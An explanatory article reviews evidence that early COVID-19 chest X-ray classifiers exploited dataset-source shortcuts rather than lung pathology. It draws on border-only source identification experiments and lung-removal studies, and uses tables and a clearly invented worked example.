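# Evidence that COVID-19 chest X-ray classifiers did not rely on lung pathology

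## COVID-19 X-ray classifiers and what it means to rely on the lungs

COVID-19 chest X-ray classifiers are computer programs, nearly all of them neural networks, that take a chest X-ray and return a probability that the patient has COVID-19. Researchers built many of them in 2020 and 2021, when laboratory tests for the virus were scarce and slow and almost every hospital had an X-ray machine. Reported accuracy was often well above 90%. Other researchers soon found that networks could do about as well with most of the lungs blacked out, and that much of the performance disappeared on X-rays from other hospitals. These findings raised the question of whether the classifiers had learned to detect the disease at all.

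### What a chest radiograph shows

An X-ray machine sends a beam through the chest onto a detector. Air lets most of the beam through and appears dark on the image, while bone, heart muscle and fluid absorb more and appear pale. The lungs appear as two dark regions, called the lung fields, on either side of the heart, with the ribs across them and the diaphragm below. Pneumonia fills some of the lungs' air spaces with fluid and cells, which appear as pale patches in the lung fields.

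*Descriptive analysis of a comparison between lung ultrasound and chest radiography* defines a ground-glass opacity as a haze that blurs the margins of the blood vessels, and a consolidation as a denser area that hides the vessels and airway walls. Here, "lung pathology" means visible signs of disease like these. For *Chest X-ray findings in a large cohort of 1117 patients*, radiologists at four centres in Lombardy read the images of people with confirmed infections. Ground-glass opacity was the most common pattern on the first X-ray and consolidation on later ones, mostly towards the edges of the lungs and in their middle and lower zones. Other viral pneumonias can look much the same, according to *Role of Imaging in Diagnosis and Management of COVID-19*.

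Many infected people have a normal chest X-ray. The Lombardy radiologists saw signs of pneumonia on 940 first X-rays, which the study reports as 80.3%, although 940 of 1,117 would be 84%. In *Chest X-ray findings monitoring COVID-19 disease course and severity*, a study of 350 patients with positive swabs, 130 had a normal first X-ray. Of those, 48 developed abnormalities later and 82 never did. These patients averaged about 42 years old, compared with 63 in Lombardy, which may explain part of the difference.

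*Diagnostic Value of Imaging Modalities for COVID-19*, a review, notes that X-rays often show nothing in the first two to four days. It cites a sensitivity of 69% for the first X-ray, meaning it showed abnormalities in 69% of infected patients. An X-ray can also miss faint haze because it flattens the whole chest into one plane. *A practical approach to imaging characteristics and standardized reporting of COVID-19* shows a 66-year-old man whose X-ray from 23 March 2020 looks no different from one taken in 2016. A CT scan from the same day in 2020, which shows the chest in cross-section, has ground-glass opacities in both lungs. So "infected" and "has visibly diseased lungs" are different labels, and in an ordinary group of patients, a classifier that uses only visible lung signs will miss some of the infected.

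A radiograph also shows signs of how it was taken. The radiographer adds a laterality marker, a letter or token that identifies the patient's left or right side, and its shape, typeface and position vary between hospitals. The image also depends on the projection, the direction in which the beam passes through the body. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, and the beam passes from back to front (posterior-anterior, PA). For patients in bed, staff place the detector behind the back, and the beam passes from front to back (anterior-posterior, AP). The heart is farther from the detector in an AP image, so it casts a larger shadow.

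During the pandemic, many COVID-19 patients had AP images because staff could bring a portable machine to the isolation room. Positioning, meaning the height of the shoulders or how much of the abdomen is in the frame, also changes the image and can mimic disease. According to *Portable Chest Radiograph*, when patients lie on their backs, the soft tissue of the chest wall can look like an opacity at the edges and base of the lungs.

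Projection may indicate how ill a patient is, but what it indicates depends on who collected the images. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, reports the share of AP images in two pairs of public collections. In the Spanish pair, AP images made up 58.1% of BIMCV-COVID-19+, a collection of COVID-19 cases, and 4.7% of PadChest, a collection from the same region with no COVID-19 cases. In the other pair, the share was lower in the mostly COVID-positive collection (26%) than in the negative one from a United States hospital (40%). A network that learned to associate AP images with COVID-19 from the Spanish pair would have learned an association that is reversed in the other pair.

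### How researchers train and test a classifier

A convolutional neural network slides small numerical filters over the image, each of which responds to a local pattern such as an edge or a texture. Later layers combine those responses into larger patterns, and the last layer turns them into a single score. That score is often the log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19, so a score of zero means a probability of 50%.

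To train the network, researchers feed it labelled images, and an optimisation program gradually adjusts the filters so that the scores fit the labels better. Nothing in this procedure specifies which part of the image is medically relevant, so the network can learn any pattern that lowers the error. When researchers have few images, they usually start from a network that others have trained on millions of everyday photographs and adjust only some of its layers, a method known as transfer learning.

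Researchers then test the network on images kept out of training. An internal test uses images from the same collections as the training images, and an external test uses images from other collections or hospitals. Small studies often use cross-validation, in which researchers split the images into, say, five parts, train the network on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been tested on.

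Accuracy, the share of correct calls, can mislead when one class is much larger. Apostolopoulos and Bessiana (2020), in *Covid-19*, compared five networks on 224 COVID-19 images and 1,204 others. One network was 84.38% accurate at telling COVID-19 from everything else, but its listed sensitivity was 0.01%, meaning it found almost no COVID-19 cases. Calling every image negative would have been 84.3% accurate. The researchers warned against judging the networks on accuracy alone.

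AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the chance that a classifier gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two positive images score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative images score 0.6 and 0.1. The positive image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0, while a value below 0.5 means the classifier tends to score negative images higher. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, a classifier can have a respectable AUC at a new hospital and still label every patient there positive.

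### The accuracy claims of 2020

Narin, Kaya and Pamuk's *Automatic Detection of Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) Using X-ray Images* (March 2020) used 100 images, 50 from COVID-19 patients and 50 normal. Their best network, ResNet50, classified 98 correctly in five-fold cross-validation, and both errors were missed COVID-19 cases. They wrote that the method could help doctors make decisions, but named the small number of COVID-19 images as the study's main problem.

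Besides the size of the sample, the source of the normal images was a problem. They came from a dataset on Kaggle, a website for data competitions. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes that dataset as 5,863 X-rays of children. A network that could tell a child's ribcage from an adult's would have done very well at the classification task.

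Apostolopoulos and Bessiana reported that VGG19, their best-scoring network, was 93.48% accurate at sorting images into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. For separating COVID-19 from the other two classes, their table lists 98.75% accuracy, but their counts of correct and incorrect classifications give 97.8%, which is the figure in the abstract.

Wang and Wong (2020), in *COVID-Net*, designed a network for the task and reported 92.4% accuracy over three classes. Only 76 of the 16,756 images in their dataset showed COVID-19, and these came from 53 patients. The reported sensitivity of 80%, single false alarm and positive predictive value of 88.9% (the share of COVID-19 calls that were right) imply that the test set held ten COVID-19 images and that the network found eight. The overall accuracy therefore mostly measured how well the network told normal lungs from non-COVID pneumonias.

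Wang and Wong knew that COVID-Net could give a right answer for a wrong reason. In a later version of the paper, with accuracy up to 93.3%, the developers used a program that highlights the areas of an image that influence the classifier's answer. In their examples it highlighted mainly the lungs, and they took this as validation that COVID-Net was not relying on embedded symbols or imaging artefacts.

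Not every result was that high. Maguolo and Nanni describe work by Castiglioni and colleagues, who trained on 250 COVID-19 and 250 healthy images from a private dataset and obtained an AUC of 0.80 on a separate test set. One lower figure proves little, since the patients may have been harder to diagnose. But researchers had obtained most of the high figures without testing their networks on images from a source absent from training. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) tabulated fifteen earlier papers, only one of which included such a test.

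### Source confounding

Most of the COVID-19 images in this early work came from one collection. In response to a shortage of images, Cohen, Morrison and Dao (2020), in *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*, gathered pictures from websites and publications and released them publicly, starting with 123 frontal X-rays. Other datasets built on this collection. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) lists at least two that consist of the same images with new annotations, so a dataset with a new name did not always include new patients.

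A classifier also needs negative images, and researchers took most of these from older collections of ordinary chest X-rays. This creates source confounding, where positive and negative images come from different collections and a classifier can predict the label by recognising the collection. In the extreme case, every positive comes from collection A and every negative from collection B, so any feature that separates A from B separates the labels equally well. That feature could be the contrast, the shape of the marker, a border left over from a journal's PDF or the age of the patients. DeGrave and colleagues call the designs of many recent studies "near worst-case confounding". Ben Ahmed and colleagues compare the situation to a radiologist who sorts X-rays by whether the year on the file is before 2020 or after, without needing to look at the picture.

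Taking both classes from one collection prevents a classifier from telling them apart by which collection they came from. *Toward Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Pulmonary Disease Classification* (2026) did this with the Cohen collection, using 478 COVID-19 images and 190 of other pneumonias. That collection was assembled from case reports, though, so smaller differences between sources can remain inside it. When each class comes from a different collection, holding back test images or drawing a larger sample from the same two collections does not help, because the differences between the collections are still there.

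Source confounding can create a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not a sign of the disease. Shortcuts can also arise within a single hospital. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, studied classifiers for a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. The drain is visible on X-rays taken after the condition has been diagnosed and treated. With the largest training set, the AUC was 0.85 when all the positive test images had drains and 0.77 when none did.

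### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The sentence "these classifiers did not rely on lung pathology" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

The claim that COVID-19 X-ray classifiers did not rely on lung pathology may mean one of three things. It may mean that a shortcut was *available*, so that something other than lung pathology predicts the label in a given set of images. This is a claim about the data, and it can be true before anyone trains a network. It may mean that a particular classifier *used* the shortcut, so that its output changes when only that cue changes. Or it may mean that shortcuts are *sufficient to explain* the result because they account for most of the reported accuracy.

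Showing that a dataset contains a shortcut does not establish that a classifier uses it, or that the shortcut explains much of the classifier's performance. Narin and colleagues' network could have used the age difference in their images, but its 98% accuracy does not show whether it did. Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the centre of each X-ray and trained a network on the remainder. This showed what information the remainder contains, but not directly whether a classifier trained on whole images uses it. A classifier may also respond to a marker so weakly that removing it would hardly change the predictions, in which case the marker explains little of its performance.

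Very high accuracy is itself a reason for suspicion. Ben Ahmed and colleagues distrusted their own AUC of 0.997 on images from their training sources, because expert radiologists find COVID-19 hard to diagnose from an X-ray alone. Their worry is fair, but such a high score is only weak evidence that a network did not rely on lung pathology. The network might pick up lung signs that people overlook, and images from published case reports may show the disease more plainly than the average patient's X-ray does.

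### An example with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers for 1,000 radiographs, 500 from patients with COVID-19 and 500 from patients without it. 495 of the positive images have a square marker and 495 of the negative ones have a round marker, so the marker style matches the label 99% of the time. A hazy patch in the lungs appears in 375 positive images and 125 negative ones, so it matches the label 75% of the time. Within each group, the marker and the haze vary independently.

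Of three possible classifiers, the first uses only the marker, the second only the haze, and the third both. The third weighs them as well as the data allow, by adding up log odds. A square marker adds ln(0.99/0.01), about 4.6, and a round one subtracts as much. Haze adds ln(0.75/0.25), about 1.1, and clear lungs subtract as much. This third classifier labels an image positive if the total is above zero.

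Researchers can run three experiments. They can erase the lungs from the images and train a new network on what is left. They can swap the marker on an image and see whether the original classifier's score changes. They can also test the original classifier at a new hospital that again has equal numbers of positive and negative patients, where the haze is as informative as before but square and round markers are equally common in both groups.

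| Classifier relies on | Accuracy (AUC), internal test | Accuracy of a new network trained without lungs | Change in log odds when the marker is swapped | Accuracy (AUC), new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 99% (0.990) | 99% | 9.2 | 50% (0.500) |
| Lung haze | 75% (0.750) | 99% | 0 | 75% (0.750) |
| Both | 99% (0.995) | 99% | 9.2 | 50% (0.625) |

Retraining with the lungs removed gives 99% in every row because the experiment trains a new classifier and doesn't test the one in dispute. It shows that the marker is available. The result would be the same if the disputed classifier looked only at the haze, so its developer could be wrongly accused of building one that relies on the marker.

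Swapping the marker tests the classifier itself. The haze-only classifier's predictions stay the same, but the other two classifiers' predictions change on every image, so they use the marker. The swap doesn't show which of those two also uses haze. To find out, the researchers would also have to edit the lungs. Adding haze leaves the marker-only classifier's score unchanged and raises the score of the classifier that uses both by 2.2.

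That classifier has learned a true sign of the disease, the haze, but the haze never decides the classification while the markers are visible, because its weight of 1.1 cannot outweigh the marker's 4.6. Scrambling the haze at random across the images leaves accuracy at 99%, while scrambling the markers lowers it to 50%. By that measure, the marker is sufficient to explain the whole result. But covering the markers, so that they add nothing to the score, lowers accuracy only to 75%, a loss of 24 of the 49 percentage points above guessing. How much of the accuracy comes from the marker therefore depends on what the researchers put in its place, and a claim about sufficiency has to specify that replacement.

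In this example, testing at the new hospital shows that two of the classifiers use the markers, but only because the markers there are uninformative. If the markers matched the label 80% of the time, the marker-only classifier would score 80% and look better than the one that uses the lungs. If every image had a square marker, the classifier that uses both would label every patient positive. Its AUC would be 0.75, however, because the marker would add the same amount to every score and only the haze would affect the ranking.

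Performance can also drop when a classifier uses no shortcut. Suppose the new hospital takes X-rays earlier in the illness, when only 60% of infected patients show haze. The haze-only classifier's performance then falls from 75% to 67.5%. DeGrave and colleagues considered a real version of this possibility, that figures in scientific publications may be more likely to show visible disease than X-rays of patients whose label comes only from a laboratory test.

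## Telling datasets apart from the image borders alone

Source confounding only matters if a network can recognise which collection an image came from. To test whether a network could do this without seeing most of the lungs, Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the centre of each radiograph and trained a network to identify the source collection from what was left. The AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections.

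Maguolo and Nanni posted the work as a preprint in April 2020, only weeks after the first accuracy claims, and published it in *Information Fusion* in 2021 with the same abstract. The figures below come from the preprint.

### The collections and the black square

The experiment used four public collections. The two large American ones were ChestX-ray8 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 108,948 images, and CheXpert, with 224,316. The third was the set of children's X-rays from Kaggle that Narin and colleagues had used for their normal images. The fourth was the Cohen collection, which then held 144 frontal X-rays.

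Maguolo and Nanni scaled each image so that its shorter side measured 360 pixels, then blacked out a central square with sides of 240, 270 or 300 pixels. On a square image, these cover 44%, 56% and 69% of the area, and the largest leaves a strip 30 pixels wide along each edge. They then resized the images to 227 by 227 pixels, the input size of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and fine-tuned AlexNet to identify which of the four collections each image came from.

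The Cohen collection was too small for its own test set, so they used cross-validation with 11 parts. As far as the records allowed, they kept all images uploaded by one doctor in the same part, because otherwise the network might have recognised a test image from having seen others from the same hospital or X-ray machine during training. The records were incomplete, so they could not be sure they had separated every hospital, and they put all images without a recorded location into one part.

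### How well the network named the source

If the borders held no information about the source, the AUC would be about 0.5. In one run, the Cohen collection could be told from NIH with an AUC of 0.928, from CheXpert with 0.987 and from the Kaggle set with 0.994. In another run, the figures were 0.921, 0.965 and 0.990. One run used the 300-pixel square and the other the 270-pixel square, but Maguolo and Nanni attribute the lower figures to the 300-pixel square in the preprint's text and to the 270-pixel square in the table heading. The two sets of figures are too close for this to affect the argument.

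The network separated the three older collections from each other even better, with AUCs above 0.995 for every pair in both runs.

They also counted how often the network chose the right collection outright. The table below gives the percentages for the 300-pixel square. The row labels in the preprint's table are out of order, but the rows can be identified by their totals. Only one adds up to 144, the size of the Cohen collection.

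| Actual source | Called NIH | Called CheXpert | Called Cohen | Called Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 93.3% | 3.7% | 3.0% | under 0.1% |
| CheXpert | 2.5% | 94.2% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Cohen (COVID-19) | 22.9% | 9.0% | 61.1% | 6.9% |
| Kaggle (children) | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 94.3% |

The network recognised 88 of the 144 Cohen images (61%), despite an AUC above 0.92. The figures can differ this much because an image counts as recognised only if Cohen gets the highest score of the four collections, while AUC depends only on how the images rank against one another.

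Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives a Cohen image a 45% probability of coming from NIH, 35% of coming from the Cohen collection and 10% for each of the others. The network would label the image NIH, which counts as an error in the table. But if a typical NIH image gets only a 5% probability of coming from the Cohen collection, the misclassified image still ranks above nearly all NIH images for that probability, and the AUC stays high. Training probably encouraged such errors, because images from the other collections outnumbered the Cohen images by at least two to one.

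Maguolo and Nanni attribute the high AUCs mainly to the network rarely mistaking an image from another collection for a Cohen image. It did so about 3% of the time, but the other test sets held about 11,000 images in total, so that rate gives roughly 330 false "Cohen" labels, compared with 88 correct ones. Maguolo and Nanni chose AUC because it does not depend on the relative sizes of the groups. Raw accuracy would have been almost meaningless, because each image from the other three collections went through all 11 trained networks, while each Cohen image went through only one.

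### Removing the obvious differences

Some differences between the collections are visible without a neural network. CheXpert images have stronger contrast than the others, and Maguolo and Nanni suspected that an image's proportions could also reveal its source.

Blacking out the center of each image before resizing it may have made the image's original proportions easier to detect. For example, if an image of 360 by 440 pixels has a 300-pixel black square in the middle, resizing the image to 227 by 227 pixels turns the square into a rectangle of about 189 by 155. The network could have inferred the original proportions from the shape of that rectangle. A classifier trained on whole images would not have had this clue, although it could have detected that the patient's body was stretched or squashed.

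In a further run, they cropped the top and bottom of the images so that the height was between 90% and 100% of the width, and applied contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation, which evens out the contrast region by region. The AUCs for the Cohen collection were then 0.921 against NIH, 0.957 against CheXpert and 0.974 against Kaggle. The classifier recognised 59 of the 144 Cohen images, compared with 88 in the earlier run, according to a table whose heading was apparently copied from the earlier one.

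The crop and the contrast adjustment made the task somewhat harder, but the classifier kept most of its ranking ability. It is unclear how much each contributed, because this run also used the smaller 240-pixel square, which leaves more of the image visible and should make the task easier.

The experiment does not show what the network used in the remaining border. It could have used laterality markers, the position of the shoulders, the amount of abdomen in the frame, or traces of how the file was processed. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes such traces in three widely used sources of early COVID-19 images. Many of the images came from PDFs of published papers, at reduced resolution, in colour format and after unknown processing. Reduced resolution affects the whole image, so it is still present in the border when the centre is covered.

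### From naming the source to doubting the diagnosis

Maguolo and Nanni's case against the accuracy claims of 2020 can be set out in three steps:

1. A network can name the source of a radiograph with most of the lungs hidden.
2. In the criticised studies, the source determines the label.
3. A network could therefore score highly in those studies without detecting any disease, so a high score does not show that it detects COVID-19.

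The experiment supports the claim that a classifier can identify an image's source dataset from its borders. Whether the source determines the label depends on how each study assembled its images. It did in Narin and colleagues' study, where every COVID-19 image came from the Cohen collection and every normal one from Kaggle. Maguolo and Nanni describe a similar design by Pereira and colleagues, who took COVID-19, healthy and pneumonia images from separate datasets. They exempt Castiglioni and colleagues from this criticism, whose positive and negative images came from a single private dataset.

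The conclusion follows if both claims hold, but it is only about what a score can prove. Maguolo and Nanni trained AlexNet to identify which collection an image came from, not to diagnose COVID-19, and they did not examine any of the published classifiers. Their result shows that a shortcut was available, but not that Narin's network or any other used it.

In their abstract they go further and conclude that the networks are learning patterns unrelated to the presence of COVID-19. This is plausible. They point out that another group's network had an AUC of 0.76 for telling pneumonia from healthy lungs on NIH images, while AlexNet could identify an image's source dataset far more reliably than that with most of the lungs covered. The source appears to be easier to learn, which is a reason to expect networks to rely on it but does not establish that they do.

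### Did the square hide enough of the lungs?

A fixed square cannot follow the outline of each patient's lungs, so some lungs extend beyond it, especially in images that are much taller than wide or in which the patient is off-centre. Maguolo and Nanni judged by eye that the square hid most of the lungs and assumed that it also removed nearly all the information about disease, but they did not measure how much lung remained visible.

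A central square is most likely to miss the edges of the lungs. This matters more for COVID-19 than for many other conditions because its haze tends to appear towards those edges, so some of the haze may have stayed visible.

Leftover haze cannot explain the results for the older collections. Neither NIH nor CheXpert contained COVID-19 cases, and both included healthy patients and patients with pneumonia, yet the network distinguished the two datasets with an AUC above 0.995. The mix of diseases may have differed, since Maguolo and Nanni used every type of case in CheXpert's small test set. But networks are much less accurate at recognising pneumonia, so a difference in mix is unlikely to produce near-perfect separation, and the borders must have held a great deal of information about the source.

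The objection is stronger for the Cohen collection, where visible haze could have contributed to the AUCs of 0.92 and above. Researchers can address it by outlining the lungs exactly and deleting them. Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021) did this in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, using a protocol that hides or emphasises chosen regions.

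Another option is to train a network on only a small patch of each image. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a method that uses a patch of 20 by 20 pixels from a seemingly blank part of the background. *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) applies the idea to cancer images, with patches from the four corners and the centre. If the patches contain nothing medically relevant, the network should do no better than chance. On a chest radiograph, a corner patch of this size would rarely include any lung, so haze could not easily explain a good result. A poor result would be less informative, because such a small patch also leaves out markers, posture and most other cues in the border.

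### Leaving one collection out

Maguolo and Nanni then adapted a design from earlier work by Cohen and colleagues on ordinary chest X-rays, which might have prevented the network from relying on the source of the images. They trained AlexNet to separate Cohen images from those of two of the older collections, and tested it on unseen Cohen images and on the older collection they had left out of training. The network therefore could not have learned to recognise the source of the negative test images.

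They ran each test with two splits of the Cohen images, one keeping each patient's images together and the other keeping each doctor's uploads together.

| Collection left out of training | AUC, images grouped by doctor | AUC, images grouped by patient |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| CheXpert | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Kaggle (children) | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The centre of every image was still black in these tests, so the figures do not measure how badly COVID-19 classifiers perform on new data. With the lungs hidden, a network in a fair test should do no better than chance, which is an AUC of 0.5. The 0.68 for NIH is worse than 0.5 because it means the network could still partly infer the answer from the borders.

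An AUC below 0.5 also departs from the ideal. An AUC of 0.36 means that the network gave a child's X-ray from Kaggle a higher COVID-19 score than a Cohen image in 64% of pairs, whereas a network with no information would do so in about half.

Maguolo and Nanni's explanation is that the Cohen collection has no distinctive look. Its images vary because doctors from all over the world contributed them, while NIH and CheXpert images are much more uniform. A network trained to separate the three collections can therefore learn to recognise NIH and CheXpert images and label everything else COVID-19. The children's X-rays look like neither, so they fall into "everything else" even more clearly than the Cohen images do, many of which resemble images from NIH or CheXpert.

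They based this on a t-SNE plot, which places images close together when the network processes them similarly. In the plot, the Cohen images lie nearer to each of the other collections than those collections lie to one another. This is suggestive at best, because t-SNE plots show which images are neighbours more reliably than they show distances between groups. But two other findings fit the explanation. In the four-way task, AlexNet's misclassified Cohen images were spread across all three of the other collections, with NIH the most common. In the left-out test, it labelled nearly every image as COVID-19, as expected if it treated anything unfamiliar as positive.

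If the explanation is right, the shortcut lay mainly in the negative images. A classifier could have scored well by recognising the collections that its images of healthy patients came from, without learning anything specific about the COVID-19 images. Testing it on COVID-19 images from a new source would not expose the problem if the negatives still came from a familiar collection, because the classifier would correctly label the new images as COVID-19 simply because they differed from that collection.

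The result of leaving out a collection of negatives depends heavily on how much that collection resembles the ones used in training, as the gap between 0.68 and 0.36 shows. Maguolo and Nanni thought the approach might help but that this dependence would make it hard to use in practice.

### A baseline without the lungs

Their main practical proposal was that every study using the Cohen collection should also report how well a network can recognise the source of images with the lungs removed. Readers could then compare this baseline with the score on whole images to judge how much of the information came from the lungs.

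Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.98 on whole images. If the border-only baseline is 0.97, a network could have obtained almost the same score from the borders, so the 0.98 is poor evidence that the classifier can diagnose COVID-19. If the baseline is 0.55, the borders probably do not explain the result.

The borders and the lungs can carry overlapping information, so the gap between the two scores does not measure how much of the performance comes from the lungs. The baseline can be high even when the classifier looks only at the lungs, as in the earlier example with the square and round markers. A high baseline means that the test cannot distinguish a good classifier from a bad one, so it does not show whether a given classifier relies on the borders.

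A low baseline is not conclusive either. Maguolo and Nanni stress that the black square removes information about the source as well as about disease, so their method gives only a minimum for how well a network can recognise a collection. A classifier that sees the whole image can still use differences in contrast or sharpness within the lungs, for example. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) tested whether a network could identify the source from the lungs alone. The baseline also depends on the network, and a more capable one than AlexNet might find cues in the border that AlexNet missed.

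Maguolo and Nanni saw two ways to make a test fair. Researchers could find negative images that resemble those in the Cohen collection, or process all the images to remove the differences between collections. Their own processing never lowered the AUC against NIH below 0.921, and they acknowledged that they were still far from an unbiased protocol.

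## Classifying COVID-19 after the lungs are cut out of the image

Maguolo and Nanni's black square left some lung visible, and their network predicted an image's source, while the published classifiers predicted a diagnosis. In 2021, two other groups cut out the lungs along their outline and trained networks to make the diagnosis from the rest of the image. On COVIDx, a widely used dataset, one of these networks classified 92.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 93.3% for the same type of network trained on whole images.

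### How a network outlines the lungs

Outlining the lungs by hand takes too long for thousands of images, so researchers train a separate network to do it. The network outputs a lung mask, an image in which every pixel is either 1 (lung) or 0 (not lung). Researchers multiply the radiograph by the mask, pixel by pixel, to black out everything except the lungs, or by the inverted mask to black out only the lungs.

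All the studies below that trained their own segmentation network used U-Net, which consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder shrinks the image in steps while its filters respond to larger and larger patterns. Its final output retains the rough location of the lungs but loses the exact position of their edges. The decoder enlarges this output in steps, and connections from the encoder restore finer detail at each step. The last layer gives each pixel a probability of being lung, and a cut-off converts the probabilities to ones and zeros.

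A U-Net learns to outline lungs from images that people have already outlined, and many COVID-19 images had no such outlines. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* started with the outlines available, trained a U-Net on them and ran it on the whole dataset. The researchers then checked the masks by eye, redrew the bad ones and repeated the process until they were satisfied. They also deleted small specks outside the lungs and widened each finished mask slightly to smooth its edge.

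A common measure of a mask's quality is the Dice coefficient, 2|A∩B| / (|A|+|B|), where A is the area the network marked as lung and B is the area in the reference outline. It is 1 if the two areas are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. The masks in that study scored 0.982. Sadre and colleagues reported F1 scores, which equal the Dice coefficient when computed over pixels, of 0.95 on images from the NIH collection and 0.918 on those from the Cohen collection.

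The gap between 0.95 and 0.918 matters because, if the error rates of Sadre's U-Net are typical, "removing the lungs" left more lung in the COVID-19 images than in the others. The U-Net missed about 3% of the lung pixels in the NIH images and about 8% in the Cohen images. COVIDx takes COVID-19 images from the Cohen collection, while some of its other images are NIH radiographs labelled by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Part of the gap may come from differing conventions, since some reference outlines for the Cohen images include the strip of lung that overlaps the heart and others leave it out.

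### Five versions of COVIDx

COVIDx is the dataset that Wang and Wong assembled for COVID-Net. The release that Sadre and colleagues used had 13,958 training images, of which 517 showed COVID-19, 5,475 showed other pneumonias and 7,966 were normal. They made four altered copies of it:

- *Lungs isolated* keeps only the lungs.
- *Lungs removed* keeps everything except the lungs.
- *Lungs framed* keeps everything inside rectangular boxes drawn around the lungs.
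- *Lungs boxed out* blackens everything inside those boxes.

Sadre and colleagues then trained five networks on each version, including the original, and tested each of the resulting 25 classifiers on images altered in the same way. Two of the networks were COVID-Net designs, which they retrained from scratch because the software that generated them was proprietary. The other three, AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-50, were pretrained on everyday photographs.

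| Network | Whole image | Lungs isolated | Lungs removed | Lungs framed | Lungs boxed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDNet-CXR3-A | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.903 | 0.917 | 0.847 |
| COVIDNet-CXR4-A | 0.913 | 0.903 | 0.913 | 0.897 | 0.863 |
| AlexNet | 0.917 | 0.887 | 0.873 | 0.910 | 0.817 |
| VGG-11 | 0.930 | 0.920 | 0.910 | 0.917 | 0.893 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.933 | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.920 | 0.897 |

These figures come from the paper's tables. The text gives 0.927 as ResNet-50's result for the isolated lungs, but the table lists it for images with the lungs removed.

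Each accuracy is the average of the network's sensitivities for normal, pneumonia and COVID-19 images, so the three classes count equally and guessing would score about 0.33. Even the lowest accuracy, AlexNet's 0.817 with the lungs boxed out, is far above that.

The paper lists 1,579 test images, but its sensitivities and predictive values fit a test set of 300, with 100 from each class. If so, the difference between ResNet-50's 0.933 and 0.927 is two images. Chance alone could move an accuracy near 0.92 by about three percentage points in either direction, so most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret on their own, including ResNet-50's better performance without the lungs than with only the lungs.

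Isolating the lungs lowered accuracy for all five networks, by one to three points. Sadre and colleagues had expected it to raise accuracy, because a network given only the lungs has less irrelevant material to learn from. Covering the lungs with boxes also lowered accuracy for all five, by 3.6 to 10 points, so the boxes did hide something useful.

The networks' sensitivities suggest that the lungs mattered much less for identifying COVID-19 than for identifying normal images and other pneumonias. Assuming 100 test images per class, the five networks together gave 86 fewer correct answers with the lungs boxed out, 40 fewer on normal images, 39 fewer on other pneumonias and only 7 fewer on COVID-19. Both COVID-Net designs identified slightly more of the COVID-19 images with the lungs boxed out than with the whole image, 88 instead of 87 and 92 instead of 89.

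If the networks had recognised COVID-19 by its haze, covering the lungs should have made them much worse at identifying it. Source confounding explains the results better, because boxes over the lungs do not hide signs of where an image came from. Sadre and colleagues point out that the COVID-19 images in COVIDx came from one data source and the others from elsewhere. The source is less useful for telling a normal chest from an ordinary pneumonia when both come from the same collection, and those are the images on which the networks did worse.

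*Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* found a larger drop in performance when only the lungs were kept. The best F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value) fell from 0.94 on whole images to 0.83 on isolated lungs for COVID-19, but only from 0.91 to 0.89 for other pneumonias. In that dataset, too, the area outside the lungs helped most with the class whose images came from different sources.

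### Deleting the lungs step by step

Sadre and colleagues compared images with and without lungs but tested no intermediate stages. Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, removed the lungs gradually and trained a network at each stage. They scaled the images to 256 by 256 pixels and shrank each lung mask by up to 100 pixels, which left little or none of it. They then blacked out the lungs with larger and larger versions of the mask, until the full mask covered them.

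They also ran the procedure in reverse, starting with only the lungs visible and widening the visible area to include most of the background. If the lungs held all the relevant information, the AUC should stay level from the start in this second series and fall towards 0.5 in the first as the lungs disappear.

The main tests distinguished pneumonia from controls and did not include COVID-19. They used three chest X-ray collections that predate the pandemic and a VGG16 network with only its last layers retrained.

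| Collection | Control images | Pneumonia images | AUC with the lungs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest | 6,790 | 2,320 | about 0.88 |
| RSNA | 20,672 | 6,012 | 0.79 |
| CheXpert | 4,878 | 992 | about 0.74 |

The PadChest results were the clearest sign of a shortcut. The AUC hardly fell as more of the lungs was removed, and in the other series it rose steadily as the images included more background. Differences in projection cannot explain this result, because Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues used only PA images from PadChest. The pattern was weaker in RSNA, although its images were harder to segment and the masks may have missed some lung. In CheXpert, adding background made no difference, but the network reached an AUC of 0.74 without the lungs.

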